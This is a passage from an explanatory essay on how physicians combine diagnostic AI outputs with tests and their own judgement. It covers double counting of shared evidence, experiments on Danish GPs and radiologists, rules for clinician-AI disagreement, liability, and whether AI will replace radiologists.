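That is correct only if the dipstick and the AI output are conditionally independent. This means that among women who all have an infection, one result tells us nothing about the other, and that the same is true among women who do not. If the AI tool had already taken full account of the dipstick, the right answer would still be 46%. The general rule therefore needs a more careful likelihood ratio:

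P(result | disease, what the physician has already used) ÷ P(result | no disease, what the physician has already used)

The table shows invented results that fit the accuracy figures above. In both rows, the AI is positive for 80 of the 100 infected women and 40 of the 100 uninfected women, and the dipstick is positive for 70 of the infected women and 50 of the uninfected women.

| | Both positive, of 100 infected women | Both positive, of 100 others | Likelihood ratio |
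|---|---|---|---|
| AI and dipstick are independent | 56 | 20 | 2.8 |
| AI has already taken full account of the dipstick | 64 | 32 | 2.0 |

Each test has the same sensitivity and specificity in both rows, so a physician who knew only those figures could not tell which row applied. The rows differ in how the two tests' results are related. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* explains that when two tests are dependent, the accuracy of the second changes with the result of the first. In the second row, the dipstick is positive for 80% of the infected women whom the AI marks positive, but for only 30% of those it misses.

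Even with complete overlap, a physician can be sure that looking at the dipstick again adds nothing only if the tool reports a full probability. A positive label alone doesn't show how the tool arrived at it. Some women get the label because of a positive dipstick and others despite a negative one. The second group probably had more worrying medical records, so among women with the label, a negative dipstick might be less reassuring than usual.

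### The information mismatch

Physicians can make a similar mistake with ordinary tests. *The information mismatch, and how to fix it* (Weisenthal and Chowdhry, 2025) gives the example of a patient with a swollen calf who may have a blood clot in the leg. The physician estimates the probability of a clot with the Wells score, which accounts for the patient's symptoms and conditions such as cancer. The physician then orders an ultrasound and updates the estimate using the sensitivity and specificity from published studies.

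The Wells score describes this patient, but the published accuracy figures are averages over many patients. An ultrasound may be more sensitive in someone with a very swollen leg, because severe disease is often easier to detect. The calculation requires the sensitivity among patients with the same signs.

Suppose ultrasound detects 90% of clots on average but only 70% in patients with mild swelling, with a specificity of 95% in both groups. A patient with mild swelling has a 15% probability of a clot before the scan, and the scan is negative. The probability of a clot is now about 2% if calculated with the average detection rate, but about 5% if calculated with the rate for patients with mild swelling.

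Weisenthal and Chowdhry say that a post-test probability calculated in the usual way will be wrong except in unusual circumstances. To avoid the error, they say, the test must be independent of the patient's other characteristics. Strictly, the two need to be independent only among patients with the same disease status, because any two useful signs of a disease will tend to occur together. The paper has no data on how large the error is in practice.

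They discuss two remedies. One is for researchers to report a test's accuracy separately for patients with different characteristics. The other is to skip sensitivity and specificity and build two risk scores, one without the test result and one that includes it. The second remedy would need many new studies and easy access to risk calculators. Many AI tools already do something similar by putting several kinds of evidence into one model. Doing so avoids the mismatch for evidence inside the model, but the physician still has to combine the model's output with everything else.

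Physicians also find the simple form of the rule difficult. *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses* (Rodman, Buckley and colleagues, 2023) compares GPT-4, a language model from 2023, with 553 practitioners who estimated probabilities for five cases in a survey from 2018 and 2019. In the breast cancer case, the correct probability after a positive test was between 3% and 9%, but the practitioners' median answer was 50%. In an abstract question where the correct answer was 2%, their median answer was 95%. GPT-4's median answers were 8% and 2%. The criticism that physicians combine AI outputs poorly with their other findings is therefore fair only if they do better with familiar tests.

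### The same signal with two names

Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) made that comparison directly in an experiment reported in *AI Adoption by Human Experts*. In late 2025, they sent a survey to every primary care clinic in Denmark, with an invitation that did not mention AI, and analysed the answers of 372 physicians from about a fifth of the clinics. Each physician read six invented cases of young women with urinary symptoms, estimated the probability of a bacterial infection and decided whether to prescribe antibiotics. The physician then saw a positive or negative test result and answered both questions again.

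The researchers randomly assigned 193 physicians to see a dipstick result and 179 to see a result from a hypothetical AI tool. They told both groups that the sensitivity was 80% and the specificity 60%, so the likelihood ratio was 2 for a positive result and one third for a negative one, as in the example above. They described the AI tool as using the patient's medical records and the dipstick result, and asked physicians to assume it was clinically approved.

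Physicians who saw a dipstick result changed their estimates by an average of 18.5 percentage points. Those who saw an AI result changed theirs by 7.6 points (41%) less. Much of the gap came from physicians who largely ignored the AI. In the AI group, 34.1% changed their estimate by less than three points in at least four of the six cases, compared with 6.7% in the dipstick group.

Huang and colleagues then measured how much weight physicians gave to each kind of result, using a version of the update rule with logarithms:

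log(post-test odds) = a × log(pre-test odds) + b × log(likelihood ratio)

A physician who followed the rule exactly would have a and b equal to 1. If b is below 1, the physician reacted too little to the result.

| Weight on the result (b) | Positive result | Negative result |
|---|---|---|
| Dipstick, all physicians | 1.07 | 1.12 |
| AI, all physicians | 0.87 | 0.55 |
| AI, without those who largely ignored it | 1.26 | 0.77 |

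The physicians used the dipstick almost perfectly, which is surprising given the survey that Rodman and colleagues describe. One reason may be that Huang and colleagues took each physician's own first estimate as the starting point and did not check whether it was right. Danish physicians also learn in training that a dipstick negative for white blood cells is good for ruling out an infection.

They had no such habit for the AI. A negative result should have changed their estimates more than a positive one, but both changed them about equally. At a pre-test probability of 30%, their weights would give about 44% after a positive AI result and 19% after a negative one, if they otherwise followed the rule, compared with the correct 46% and 12.5%. Even the physicians who did use the AI reacted too weakly to its negative results. They had its sensitivity and specificity, so publishing a tool's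 accuracy is not enough to make physicians use it as they use a familiar test.

Huang and colleagues are not quite right to argue that anyone following the rule should have responded equally to both results because their accuracy was the same. The AI drew on medical records, and the physicians had already read about the woman's age, diabetes and prescriptions when they made their first estimate. By Weisenthal and Chowdhry's reasoning, a careful physician might therefore have responded a little less to the AI. But the overlap could hardly justify ignoring the AI altogether, because the cases contained little history and the AI did not use current symptoms.

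Physicians might also have doubted that a hypothetical program was as accurate as the researchers said. In written answers, those who used the AI more often mentioned its accuracy or that it drew on more data than they had. Those who ignored it more often mentioned general distrust or a lack of transparency. One described it as "a computer program based on data and not clinical practice".

The physicians who ignored the AI did not seem to be worse doctors. National records showed no clear difference in their clinics' antibiotic prescribing or avoidable hospital admissions, although their clinics relied more on telephone consultations and less on microscopes. Nobody mentioned legal liability, perhaps because malpractice lawsuits are almost unknown in Denmark.

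### When physicians saw both results

In the second part of the experiment, the same physicians read three more cases and saw an AI result together with a dipstick result that always agreed with it. The researchers told a random half that the AI had already used the dipstick result and the other half that it had not. The second group should have reacted much more strongly, because for them the dipstick result was new evidence.

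The two groups reacted almost identically. Their average changes in estimate differed by 0.2 percentage points, and the data rule out a difference of more than about three. After two positive results, physicians in both groups changed their estimates as if the odds had tripled. On average, the odds should have risen by a factor of about 2.4 if the AI had used the dipstick and 4.2 if it had not. Economists call this failure to account for shared information correlation neglect.

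Physicians responded to two negative results as if the odds had fallen to a quarter of their previous value. This response was slightly too weak when the AI had used the dipstick, and far too weak when it had not. The experiment therefore shows that physicians made no adjustment for the overlap, even though the researchers had just explained it to them, but not that they always count shared evidence twice.

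These errors affected treatment. Physicians who had intended to prescribe antibiotics changed their minds about 40% of the time after a negative dipstick result, compared with about 25% of the time after a negative AI result. After a positive result, prescribing did not differ significantly between the two.

Huang and colleagues also compared the same physicians' decisions in similar cases, first with a positive AI result alone and later with both a positive AI result and a positive dipstick result that the AI had already used. The share who prescribed rose from 8.5% to about 17%. This comparison is weaker than the others because the cases with both results always came later, and because a physician can still learn something from a dipstick when the AI gives only a label.

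Huang and colleagues could not determine which prescriptions were wrong, because the patients were invented and had no true diagnosis. But unnecessary antibiotics promote resistant bacteria, so even an accurate tool could do harm if physicians discount it mainly when its output is reassuring.

### Radiologists and a more accurate AI

The dipstick result and the AI output were separate findings that a physician could list and compare. A radiologist who reads an X-ray with help from AI has a harder task, because the radiologist and the AI both draw on the same image and neither can identify exactly which evidence they share.

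In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues studied 227 radiologists who read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. The radiologists saw some X-rays alone, some with the patient's clinical history, some with an AI's probabilities for various conditions, and some with both. The AI was trained on about 224,000 X-rays but had no access to clinical histories. The researchers judged every answer against the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists, because most of these conditions have no definitive test.

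The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Giving them its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average, even though their estimates moved about 18% of the way toward the AI's. Clinical histories reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%, so the histories gave them useful information that the AI lacked.

The average combines two opposite effects. Radiologists became more accurate when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent, and less accurate when it gave a probability in the middle range. Additional information should never make someone who follows the update rule less accurate on average, so the radiologists must have been using the AI's output wrongly.

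Agarwal and colleagues fitted a formula like the Danish one to the radiologists' estimates. In the version that fitted best, the radiologists made two mistakes. They gave the AI too little weight relative to their own judgement, which is called automation neglect. The weights were 0.88 for their own evidence and 0.26 for the AI's. They also treated the AI's prediction as independent of what they had seen on the X-ray.

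Giving the AI output too little weight cannot explain why the AI made some readings worse, because a radiologist who moves in the right direction but not far enough still ends up closer to the right answer. But ignoring the overlap between the AI output and the radiologist's other findings can move the radiologist in the wrong direction.

Suppose that 10% of X-rays show a certain abnormality. A radiologist sees a faint shadow, considers the patient's history, and puts the probability at 30%. The AI gives 40%. Compared with the 10% base rate, this looks like strong evidence. Its likelihood ratio is 6, which would raise the radiologist's estimate to 72%. But the AI's 40% may come from the same shadow. If so, the right estimate might still be 30%, or even lower if the AI normally gives more than 40% when such a shadow is a real abnormality. A radiologist who ignored the overlap but gave the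 AI a weight of 0.26 would end up at about 41%, moving too far towards the AI despite undervaluing it.

In the experiment, treating the AI as independent evidence pointed in the wrong direction for 22.5% of the readings.

### Why the best design seldom shows the AI to a radiologist

Agarwal and colleagues then asked who should read each X-ray: the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who can see the AI's prediction. For each level of the AI's prediction, they added the cost of mistakes to the cost of the radiologist's time (about $10 a case) and chose the option with the lowest total.

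If radiologists followed the update rule, the best design would have the AI handle the cases where it was confident and show radiologists its prediction in all the others. Given how radiologists actually behaved, showing them the prediction was seldom the best choice. When the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent, it did better alone than a radiologist who could see its prediction, and seeing the prediction didn't make the radiologist faster. When the AI was uncertain, radiologists did worse if they saw its prediction.

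For one common finding, white patches in the lungs, the best design involved a radiologist in 51% of cases if missing the finding was very harmful. In most of those cases, the radiologist did not see the AI's prediction. The effect of such a division of work on radiologists' jobs would depend on more than accuracy.

This result is limited to an AI from 2019 and to one finding at a time, and it measures agreement with specialists rather than the patients' true condition. Radiologists who receive only the cases that were difficult for the AI might also start to read them differently. Agarwal and colleagues say that many more cases should go to radiologists using AI if radiologists could learn to combine the evidence correctly. The participants had studied 50 examples of the AI's output and answered questions about it, but this short introduction was not enough to teach them to do so.

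Some radiologists do benefit from AI. In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, Martin (2026) reanalysed the same experiment using 15 findings instead of the two main ones, and counted an answer as correct if it fell on the right side of 50%. Average accuracy was 90.1% without AI and 90.6% with it. Less accurate radiologists gained more. Among equally accurate radiologists, those whose confidence matched their accuracy also gained more. This fits the update rule, which starts from the physician's own estimate, because a physician who is too sure of that estimate will give the AI too little influence. The evidence is modest, and the link with confidence was not statistically significant in several of Martin's additional checks.

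Experience might also help. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed 389 radiologists at a US health system that had introduced an AI to detect blood clots in the lungs. In the first year, they rejected 30% of the clots the AI reported. By the second year, they rejected 12%. They may have learned when the AI was right, or they may have stopped checking it carefully. These explanations have opposite implications for patients, and it is impossible to tell from rates of agreement which is correct.

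### Is accuracy enough for clinicians?

Most of the 23 British clinicians interviewed about ECG software for *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications* (Hughes-Noehrer, Channer and colleagues, 2025) said they would not need to know how an AI reached its answer if high accuracy was guaranteed. An emergency physician said, "I actually want to know less", because staff were already overwhelmed. Another clinician compared the AI to experienced colleagues, who also rely partly on instinct.

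A few disagreed. They wanted to know an algorithm's weaknesses, or to reassure patients that they understood the machines they used. The interviewers were developing an explainable ECG algorithm, so they had no obvious reason to play down the demand for explanations. But they asked about a guarantee that no real tool can offer. The same clinicians had little faith in their existing ECG software, which one called "wildly inaccurate", and several had learned in training to ignore it.

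Other clinicians put more emphasis on understanding. Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, surveyed 57 emergency and intensive care staff at a US health system, and 79% said understanding an AI's outputs increases their trust. The share who would trust an AI fell from 75% for stable patients to 44% for critically ill ones. In *The Perceived Roles of AI in Clinical Practice*, a survey of academic physicians, 58% of the 144 who said they had not adopted AI gave poor understanding of it as a reason, and 56% gave distrust of its accuracy.

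The answer also depends on the task and the person. Clinicians in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* thought explanations mattered more for complicated decisions and for junior staff. A nurse said that an AI assigning a patient to a bed needed less explanation than one diagnosing pneumonia. *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, a study of HIV care, found that clinicians wanted to know why an AI had marked a patient as high risk, though not all of them did, and not in every case.

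These preferences matter because physicians who distrust a tool may ignore it, as a third of the Danish group did. They are weaker evidence of what physicians need to combine results well. More than 75% of the Danish physicians thought it important to see the dipstick result separately, although fewer than 30% thought they could interpret it better than the AI. When they saw it, they did not account for the AI having already used it.

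One of the British clinicians raised the more practical concern that ECG models lack the context needed for a diagnosis because their only input is the ECG. A list of the model's inputs can address that concern without an explanation of how the model works.

### Does combining evidence require interpretability?

To apply the update rule, a physician needs the likelihood ratio of the AI's output among patients with the same findings, but does not need to know how the tool produced that output. A list of the tool's inputs is a good start, because it shows where evidence could be counted twice. If the list includes the dipstick result, the physician should be wary of counting that result again.

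The list of inputs is not enough, however, because a finding that is missing from it may still overlap with one that is on it, as palpitations may with an ECG recording. The problem is worse when the input is an image. A radiologist who knows that the AI used the same X-ray knows that their own reading and the AI's output share evidence, but not how much.

Physicians can avoid counting a finding twice if the model is simple enough to read. With a points score such as CHA₂DS₂-VASc, the physician can see exactly how many points age contributed and avoid adding more for it. If a tool is opaque but has named inputs, someone can roughly estimate an input's effect by changing it, such as switching the dipstick result from positive to negative, and seeing how the output changes. For an image, a faithful explanation might show that the AI and the radiologist relied on the same shadow, but the explanations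 tested so far have not reliably helped physicians judge outputs.

Researchers can also measure the overlap without understanding the model. If they have cases with the AI's output, the physician's findings and the true diagnosis, they can count how often the results occur together, as in the table of dipstick results. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* describes statistical tests for this dependence, and *Conditional independence as a statistical assessment of evidence integration processes* explains how to check whether two results can be combined as if they were independent.

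Agarwal and colleagues used a simple statistical formula to combine each radiologist's estimate, made without AI, with the AI's prediction. The formula ranked 88% of pairs of cases correctly, compared with 85% for the AI alone. Combining the estimates this way did not require anyone to interpret the AI or the radiologists. The radiologists had the information needed for a better answer but weighed it poorly.

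This approach needs a lot of data. Ten findings that can each be present or absent have 1,024 possible combinations, so no study could report a likelihood ratio for every one. Researchers would have to assume that most findings combine in a simple way. An unusual finding might not appear in the data, so the physician would have to judge its importance unaided.

It also matters who combines the findings. The Danish physicians knew that the AI had used the dipstick, but knowing this made no difference. An interpretable model would have given them the same information in more detail, but there is little reason to think they would have used it better without training.

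Huang and colleagues suggest two designs that could address the problem. A tool could combine all the test results and show the physician only the final answer. This would prevent double counting, but it would also hide evidence that physicians want to see and keep them from noticing an incorrect dipstick result. Or a tool could use only information that the physician does not have. The physician could then multiply the likelihood ratios with less risk of overlap, but would need training to do it properly. Huang and colleagues also suggest choosing a threshold at which sensitivity and specificity are equal, because physicians tend to treat positive and negative results as equally informative.

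Physicians could also enter their own estimate before seeing the AI's, and software could combine the two. Agarwal and colleagues mention such a system but leave it for later research, because physicians might change their estimates once they knew how the software would use them. For example, a radiologist worried about missing a cancer might enter 60% when their real estimate was 30%, to keep the combined figure high.

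## What should a physician do when the tool disagrees?

Weighing a tool's output against other findings is hardest when the two point to opposite diagnoses. Suppose a man arrives at an emergency department with sudden breathlessness, and his physician reads the CT scan of his lungs as normal. An AI tool labels the same scan "pulmonary embolism" (a blood clot in a lung artery) and gives no reason. An untreated clot can kill him, but the drugs that treat it can cause serious bleeding. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) begins with a similar case.

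*A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* calls this the reconciliation problem, an idea it takes from Krishnan. The problem is how much physicians should change their confidence in their own judgement when they can't follow the reasoning behind a tool's output. If a colleague had disagreed about the scan, the physician could have asked where the clot was. The colleague might have pointed to a shadow the physician had dismissed as a blur, and one of them might have changed their mind.

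### Why a blood test seldom contradicts the physician

The physician could also order a D-dimer test, which measures a fragment that clots release as they break down. A high result makes a clot more likely, but infection, recent surgery and pregnancy also raise the level. A physician who doubts that the man has a clot can therefore accept the high result and keep their own diagnosis. If the number looks wrong, the laboratory can repeat the test.

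Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, make a similar distinction between AI tools, using the cardiologist Eric Topol's five-level scale. Tools on the lowest two levels supply information or deal with part of a problem, and only the physician makes a diagnosis. From the third level up, a tool produces a complete diagnosis, which can contradict the physician's.

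Kempt and Nagel consider treating even a tool's complete diagnosis as one more piece of evidence, like a D-dimer result. They reject this because physicians treat a second opinion as the judgement of an equal. Physicians may treat colleagues that way without having to treat software that way. They can use the tool's label as evidence if they know how often it is right for similar patients, but they seldom know this.

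### Should the more reliable one prevail?

Computational reliabilism bases justified belief on an algorithm's reliability, which suggests that a physician who disagrees with the tool should follow whichever of them is more reliable. Pozzi and colleagues find versions of this answer in earlier work. Bjerring and Busch argued that a physician's duty to form accurate beliefs supports adopting the verdict of a superior AI system, though they worried about the effect on patient-centred care. Thomas Grote and Philipp Berens discussed a case in which a dermatologist and an algorithm reach different diagnoses with similar confidence. They thought the dermatologist could reasonably defer, since the algorithm had probably been trained and tested using several experts' opinions.

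Mishra, in *Black-box AI in Medicine*, also argues that physicians don't need an explanation of a model's output to decide whether to defer to it. They still need to know how reliable the model's output and their own judgment are when the two disagree, which overall accuracy does not show.

Suppose the physician is right about 90% of patients, both those with a clot and those without, and the tool is right about 94% of each group. If their errors are independent, the share of disagreements in which the tool is right is:

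t × (1 − p) ÷ [t × (1 − p) + p × (1 − t)]

Here t is the tool's accuracy and p is the physician's. The tool is right in 64% of the disagreements, and the physician is right in the other 36% despite being less accurate overall.

The direction of the disagreement matters even more. The table shows what would happen with 10,000 such patients, 1,000 of whom have a clot.

| | Clot | No clot | Who is usually right |
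|---|---|---|---|
| Tool positive, physician negative | 94 | 486 | Physician (84%) |
| Tool negative, physician positive | 54 | 846 | Tool (94%) |

Most of these patients have no clot, so when the physician and the tool disagree, the negative answer is usually right. The breathless man belongs in the first row. A physician who deferred to the tool because of its better overall record would accept a diagnosis that is wrong for 84% of the patients in that row.

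But the physician should not ignore the tool either. After the normal reading, the man had about a 1% chance of a clot, and the tool's label raises it to 16%. That may be high enough to justify treatment even though he probably has no clot, as with the premature baby who might develop sepsis.

As with the generality problem, a reliabilist can ask for a narrower record, one covering only cases where the tool was positive and the physician negative. That is the right record, but a single hospital would collect it slowly. A hospital that scanned 500 such patients a year would see only about 29 of these disagreements, and someone would have to establish whether the tool or the physician was right in each.

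Pozzi and colleagues raise two other objections to deference. The first is that studies often exaggerate how well AI performs compared with physicians. This objection will weaken as tools improve, and it does not apply to a tool that has already outperformed physicians in a fair trial. The second objection, which is more likely to last, is that the physician has often seen and heard things that the tool was not given, such as how ill the patient looks or how he describes his pain.

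### The broken leg

The psychologist Paul Meehl, who compared clinicians' forecasts with statistical ones in the 1950s, gave the standard example of such a fact. A sociologist's formula gives a 90% probability that a professor will go to the cinema tonight. Then the family doctor reports that the professor has just broken a leg. No sensible person would keep the 90% estimate, however good the formula's record, because the formula didn't account for broken legs.

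In 1942, the psychologist Gordon Allport had gone much further in criticizing statistical prediction, arguing that the rate of reoffending among delinquents in general gives no information about the chances of one delinquent, who will either offend again or not. Meehl agreed that every case is unique but denied that this makes group figures useless. Someone forced to play a single round of Russian roulette would much rather have one loaded chamber in the revolver than five. Likewise, the fact that the breathless man either has a clot or does not is no reason to ignore the 16%.

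In the embolism case, a "broken leg" might be a two-year-old scan from another hospital that shows the same shadow. The shadow would then probably be a scar from an earlier clot, and the physician would have a good reason to overrule the tool.

Meehl also warned that people too often think they have found an exception like the broken leg. A broken leg is easy to verify and almost certain to keep someone at home, while a clinician's reason for making an exception is often a vague impression or a doubtful theory. In a 1989 review, Meehl, Robyn Dawes and David Faust concluded that clinicians who could override a formula made more wrong changes than right ones.

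Physicians should rarely overrule a tool that is usually right. Suppose a tool gives a yes-or-no answer and is wrong for 10 patients in 100. A physician who overrules it for 20 of the 100 can correct at most 10 mistakes and must turn at least 10 right answers into wrong ones, so even catching every mistake would leave the total unchanged. To improve on the tool's accuracy, the physician has to be right in more than half of the cases where they overrule it.

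The exceptional fact must also be missing from the tool's evidence. Pozzi and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a hypothetical tool called PE-TER, which recommends treatment for embolisms about as well as clinicians do. PE-TER recommends a full dose of blood thinners for a 75-year-old patient with a small clot, chronic kidney disease and a history of bleeding in the gut. The physician, Dr. Parker, would rather monitor the patient without drugs, and clinical guidelines allow either choice.

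The patient's history of bleeding looks like a "broken leg", a fact the physician knows and the tool leaves out. But PE-TER is described as adjusting its advice for patients at high risk of bleeding, so Dr. Parker may be counting the same fact twice if she overrules it because of that history. The patient has also told her that he is worried about blood thinners because he has had bad experiences with them. PE-TER is not described as taking a patient's attitude to the risk into account, so his worry gives her a better reason to depart from the recommendation.

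A list of the tool's inputs helps physicians tell these cases apart. But Pozzi and colleagues point out that the more kinds of evidence a tool combines, the harder it is for the physician to judge how much each one affected the output.

### The rule of disagreement

Kempt and Nagel propose a "rule of disagreement", under which the physician in charge makes a diagnosis first. If an autonomous diagnostic system agrees, the physician can proceed. If it contradicts the diagnosis, another physician has to give a second opinion, so that the first neither defers to the system nor overrules it alone. Kempt and Nagel base the rule on breast cancer screening in Germany, where a second expert automatically checks the first one's reading.

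Kempt and Nagel base their argument on a difference between colleagues and software. Two physicians who disagree can exchange reasons until one convinces the other, or until both see that they need more evidence. A physician can't do this with an opaque tool, and adjusting its settings until it gives a sensible answer would defeat the purpose of the check. Choosing between the physician's judgment and the tool's output therefore settles what to do without resolving the disagreement. Kempt and Nagel think interpretable models help only a little, because physicians have to read their own assumptions into what the model shows.

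Kempt and Nagel imagine a physician who asks a colleague with an excellent record for a second opinion. The colleague disagrees but dies before they can discuss it. Kempt and Nagel say that we would not allow the physician simply to adopt the dead colleague's diagnosis, since the colleague can no longer take responsibility for it. This seems right, but a sensible physician would still take the colleague's opinion very seriously and look at the scan again. The analogy therefore supports treating the tool's output as evidence, which is the option they rejected.

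A better justification for the rule is that a second physician's reading is a further test, whether or not anyone exchanges reasons. Suppose the second physician, who is also right 90% of the time, reads the man's scan without knowing either earlier answer. If this physician's errors are independent of the others', a negative reading lowers the probability of a clot from 16% to about 2%, and a positive one raises it to about 64%. The reading helps less if the second physician already knows what the first one thought.

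It also matters whether the first physician makes a diagnosis before seeing the tool's answer. Kempt and Nagel, in *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions*, acknowledge that physicians might look at the answer first and work backwards to a matching diagnosis. They suggest appealing to professional ethics and using software that responds only after the physician has entered a diagnosis. The software seems safer, since a busy physician has a motive to avoid triggering a second opinion. Kempt and Nagel would relax the rule where no doctor is available, because a diagnosis from a tool may be better than none.

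### Does agreement need checking too?

Jongsma and Sand (2022), in *Agree to disagree*, object that the rule treats agreement as if it needed no justification. Two physicians can reach the same conclusion for different reasons or by coincidence, and both can be wrong. A physician who takes an opaque tool's output as confirmation cannot find out whether the tool detected the same signs. Jongsma and Sand conclude that if disagreement calls for a second physician, agreement does too. The tool would then slow diagnosis, which they see as a possible reason to reject the rule.

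How serious the objection is depends on whether the physician and the tool make the same mistakes. In the invented example, they agree about 8,520 of the 10,000 patients. If their errors are independent, they are both wrong about only 60 patients, including six whose clots they both miss. But small clots may be hard for both to see. Suppose the tool misses half of the 100 clots the physician misses. Its overall sensitivity could still be 94%, but 50 people with a clot would go home without a second look.

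Jongsma and Sand are right that agreement between the physician and the tool can be dangerous. Instead of assigning a second physician to every patient, a hospital could have someone recheck a random sample of the scans on which the two agreed. This would show roughly how often they make the same mistake, at a small fraction of the cost.

Benjamin Lang and colleagues question whether second opinions involve the exchange of reasons that Kempt and Nagel describe. Their doubt is reasonable, because a specialist's opinion may arrive as two lines in a patient's record, and the physician may accept it because the specialist is usually right. The physician then treats the specialist much like a tool with a good track record. Kempt and Nagel could reply that the physician can still phone the specialist, and that specialists who expect questions have a reason to be careful.

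*Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers* reports interviews about software for detecting melanoma. Some clinicians who already used AI for second opinions compared it to a colleague with more expertise, some to a peer and others to someone less expert. One general practitioner called it "swarm intelligence". Experienced clinicians sometimes used it when they were still unsure after their own assessment. Kempt and Nagel's rule would be of little help to them, because a tool cannot contradict a physician who has not settled on a diagnosis.

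### What each response requires

Pozzi and colleagues point out that finding a second physician may take too long when a patient might have an embolism. The second physician might also suggest a third treatment, leaving the first with three opinions to reconcile. They argue that physicians should not always try to resolve a disagreement in favour of one side. The disagreement may mean that the evidence is uncertain, and the physician could respond by reconsidering the diagnosis, repeating a test or adjusting a dose. In their example, Dr. Parker could settle on a short course of blood thinners.

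That might be a good plan for this patient, but a compromise is not safer just because it lies between two recommendations. A short course could expose him to bleeding and still fail to prevent another clot. Dr. Parker would need evidence for the compromise, just as she would for either original plan.

A further test can provide new information without anyone having to decide whether the physician or the tool deserves more trust. For the breathless man, the physician could order an ultrasound of the legs, where many lung clots begin. If it shows a clot, the patient will probably need blood thinners whatever the CT scan shows. A normal ultrasound would be less helpful, since many people with a clot in the lung have none left in their legs.

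The table compares the main responses.

| Response | What the physician needs to know | When it works badly |
|---|---|---|
| Defer to the tool | How often the tool is right in disagreements of this kind | Few similar cases have a known outcome |
| Override it and state the reasons | A relevant fact that the tool did not use | The "fact" is only an impression, or the tool already used it |
| Ask another physician | Whether a competent colleague can judge the case independently and in time | The colleague shares the first physician's blind spots |
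| Order a further test | How accurate and risky the test is, and whether it uses different evidence | No such test exists, or the patient cannot wait |

None of these requires an explanation of the tool's output, although a faithful one would help most with overriding, because it could show whether the tool had used the fact in question. A safe, independent test seems the best choice when one is available quickly. The closest substitute is a second physician who does not know the earlier answers. If there is no time for either, the physician should go by the record for similar disagreements and depart from it only for something as clear as a broken leg.

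Pozzi and colleagues reject any standard protocol because disagreements have too many sources. They are right that no single response suits every case, but a hospital can still decide in advance which tests to use and which colleagues to call. This would help a physician facing a possible embolism at three in the morning.

### Who is responsible?

Official guidance mostly protects the physician's power to overrule a tool. Under the American Medical Association's 2024 principles, which Pozzi and colleagues quote, medical decisions should, with few exceptions, involve a human who can override the AI. The World Health Organization also said in its 2021 guidance that clinicians must be able to override AI. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to disregard or reverse its output, although this duty does not yet bind makers of medical devices.

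Pozzi and colleagues complain that such texts leave physicians to work out when overriding is justified. They also note that little research exists on patients harmed because someone overruled a correct AI. In their own example, staff at an English theme park overrode a computerised safety system in 2015, causing a rollercoaster crash that seriously injured five people.

The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license US physicians, went further in 2024. Its guidance holds physicians responsible for how they respond to an AI's recommendation. They should document why if they depart from it, and they should also be able to give a rationale if they follow it. Following a recommendation without a rationale may fall below the standard of care even if the patient does well. This fits Jongsma and Sand's view that agreement needs justifying too. The guidance leaves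 open whether "the tool is usually right in cases like this" would count as a rationale.

A second opinion spreads moral responsibility more than legal responsibility. Kempt and Nagel say that the physician in charge normally remains legally responsible for the final diagnosis. They add that it would be unreasonable to blame that physician alone if a colleague's mistaken opinion had changed the physician's mind. With a further test, the physician is responsible, as usual, for choosing the test and acting on it, and the people who carry it out are responsible for doing so properly.

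Lawsuits may nevertheless push physicians to defer to the tool. In an experiment that Michael Bernstein and colleagues published in 2025, people acting as jurors were more likely to side with the patient when a radiologist had missed an abnormality that an AI had found. A radiologist who knows this might report a clot they do not believe is there, and the patient would then face the risk of bleeding.

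Manufacturers can also be liable. A new EU directive treats software as a product and makes its manufacturer liable for harm caused by defects, even if the patient doesn't prove negligence. It covers products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. But a wrong label does not by itself prove that a tool is defective, since a tool that is accurate for 94% of patients will be wrong about the other 6% even when it works as its maker promised.

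## Will AI replace physicians or supplement them?

When a laboratory reports a potassium of 6.1, a physician still has to decide what the result means for the patient and choose a treatment. An AI tool that returns a diagnosis does part of this interpreting. Sánchez's review of how AI affects physicians' reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), contrasts laboratory analysers, which supply data for clinicians to interpret, with AI systems, which supply interpretations. Wu similarly writes in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* (2026) that CT and MRI gave radiologists more to interpret, whereas AI can begin to do the interpreting.

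AI could replace physicians at a single task, such as measuring a nodule, or replace one of the two radiologists who read each mammogram in some screening programmes. Obuchowicz, Piórkowski and colleagues (2026) point out in *Will AI Replace Physicians in the Near Future?* that to replace the whole profession, AI would also have to examine patients, carry out procedures and answer legally for the results.

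### Hinton's forecast

In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. According to Inside Story, he said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, but added that it might take ten.

Ten years later, the United States has a shortage of radiologists. The number of radiologists has grown by about 10% since the forecast, according to *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). In May 2026 there were 7,469 job postings for radiologists, and 1,470 of them had been open for more than 60 days. Average pay reached $571,000 in 2025. CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* cites a government projection that employment in radiology will grow by 5% from 2024 to 2034, compared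 with 3% across all occupations.

The economist Joshua Gans, who was at the conference, separates Hinton's prediction from his advice. The advice was bad because following it would have made the shortage worse. The prediction that AI would read images better than radiologists looks more reasonable, since even the 2019 AI in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues was more accurate than most of the radiologists. Hinton said in 2025 that his forecast had been only about image analysis, and he now expects radiologists to work with AI.

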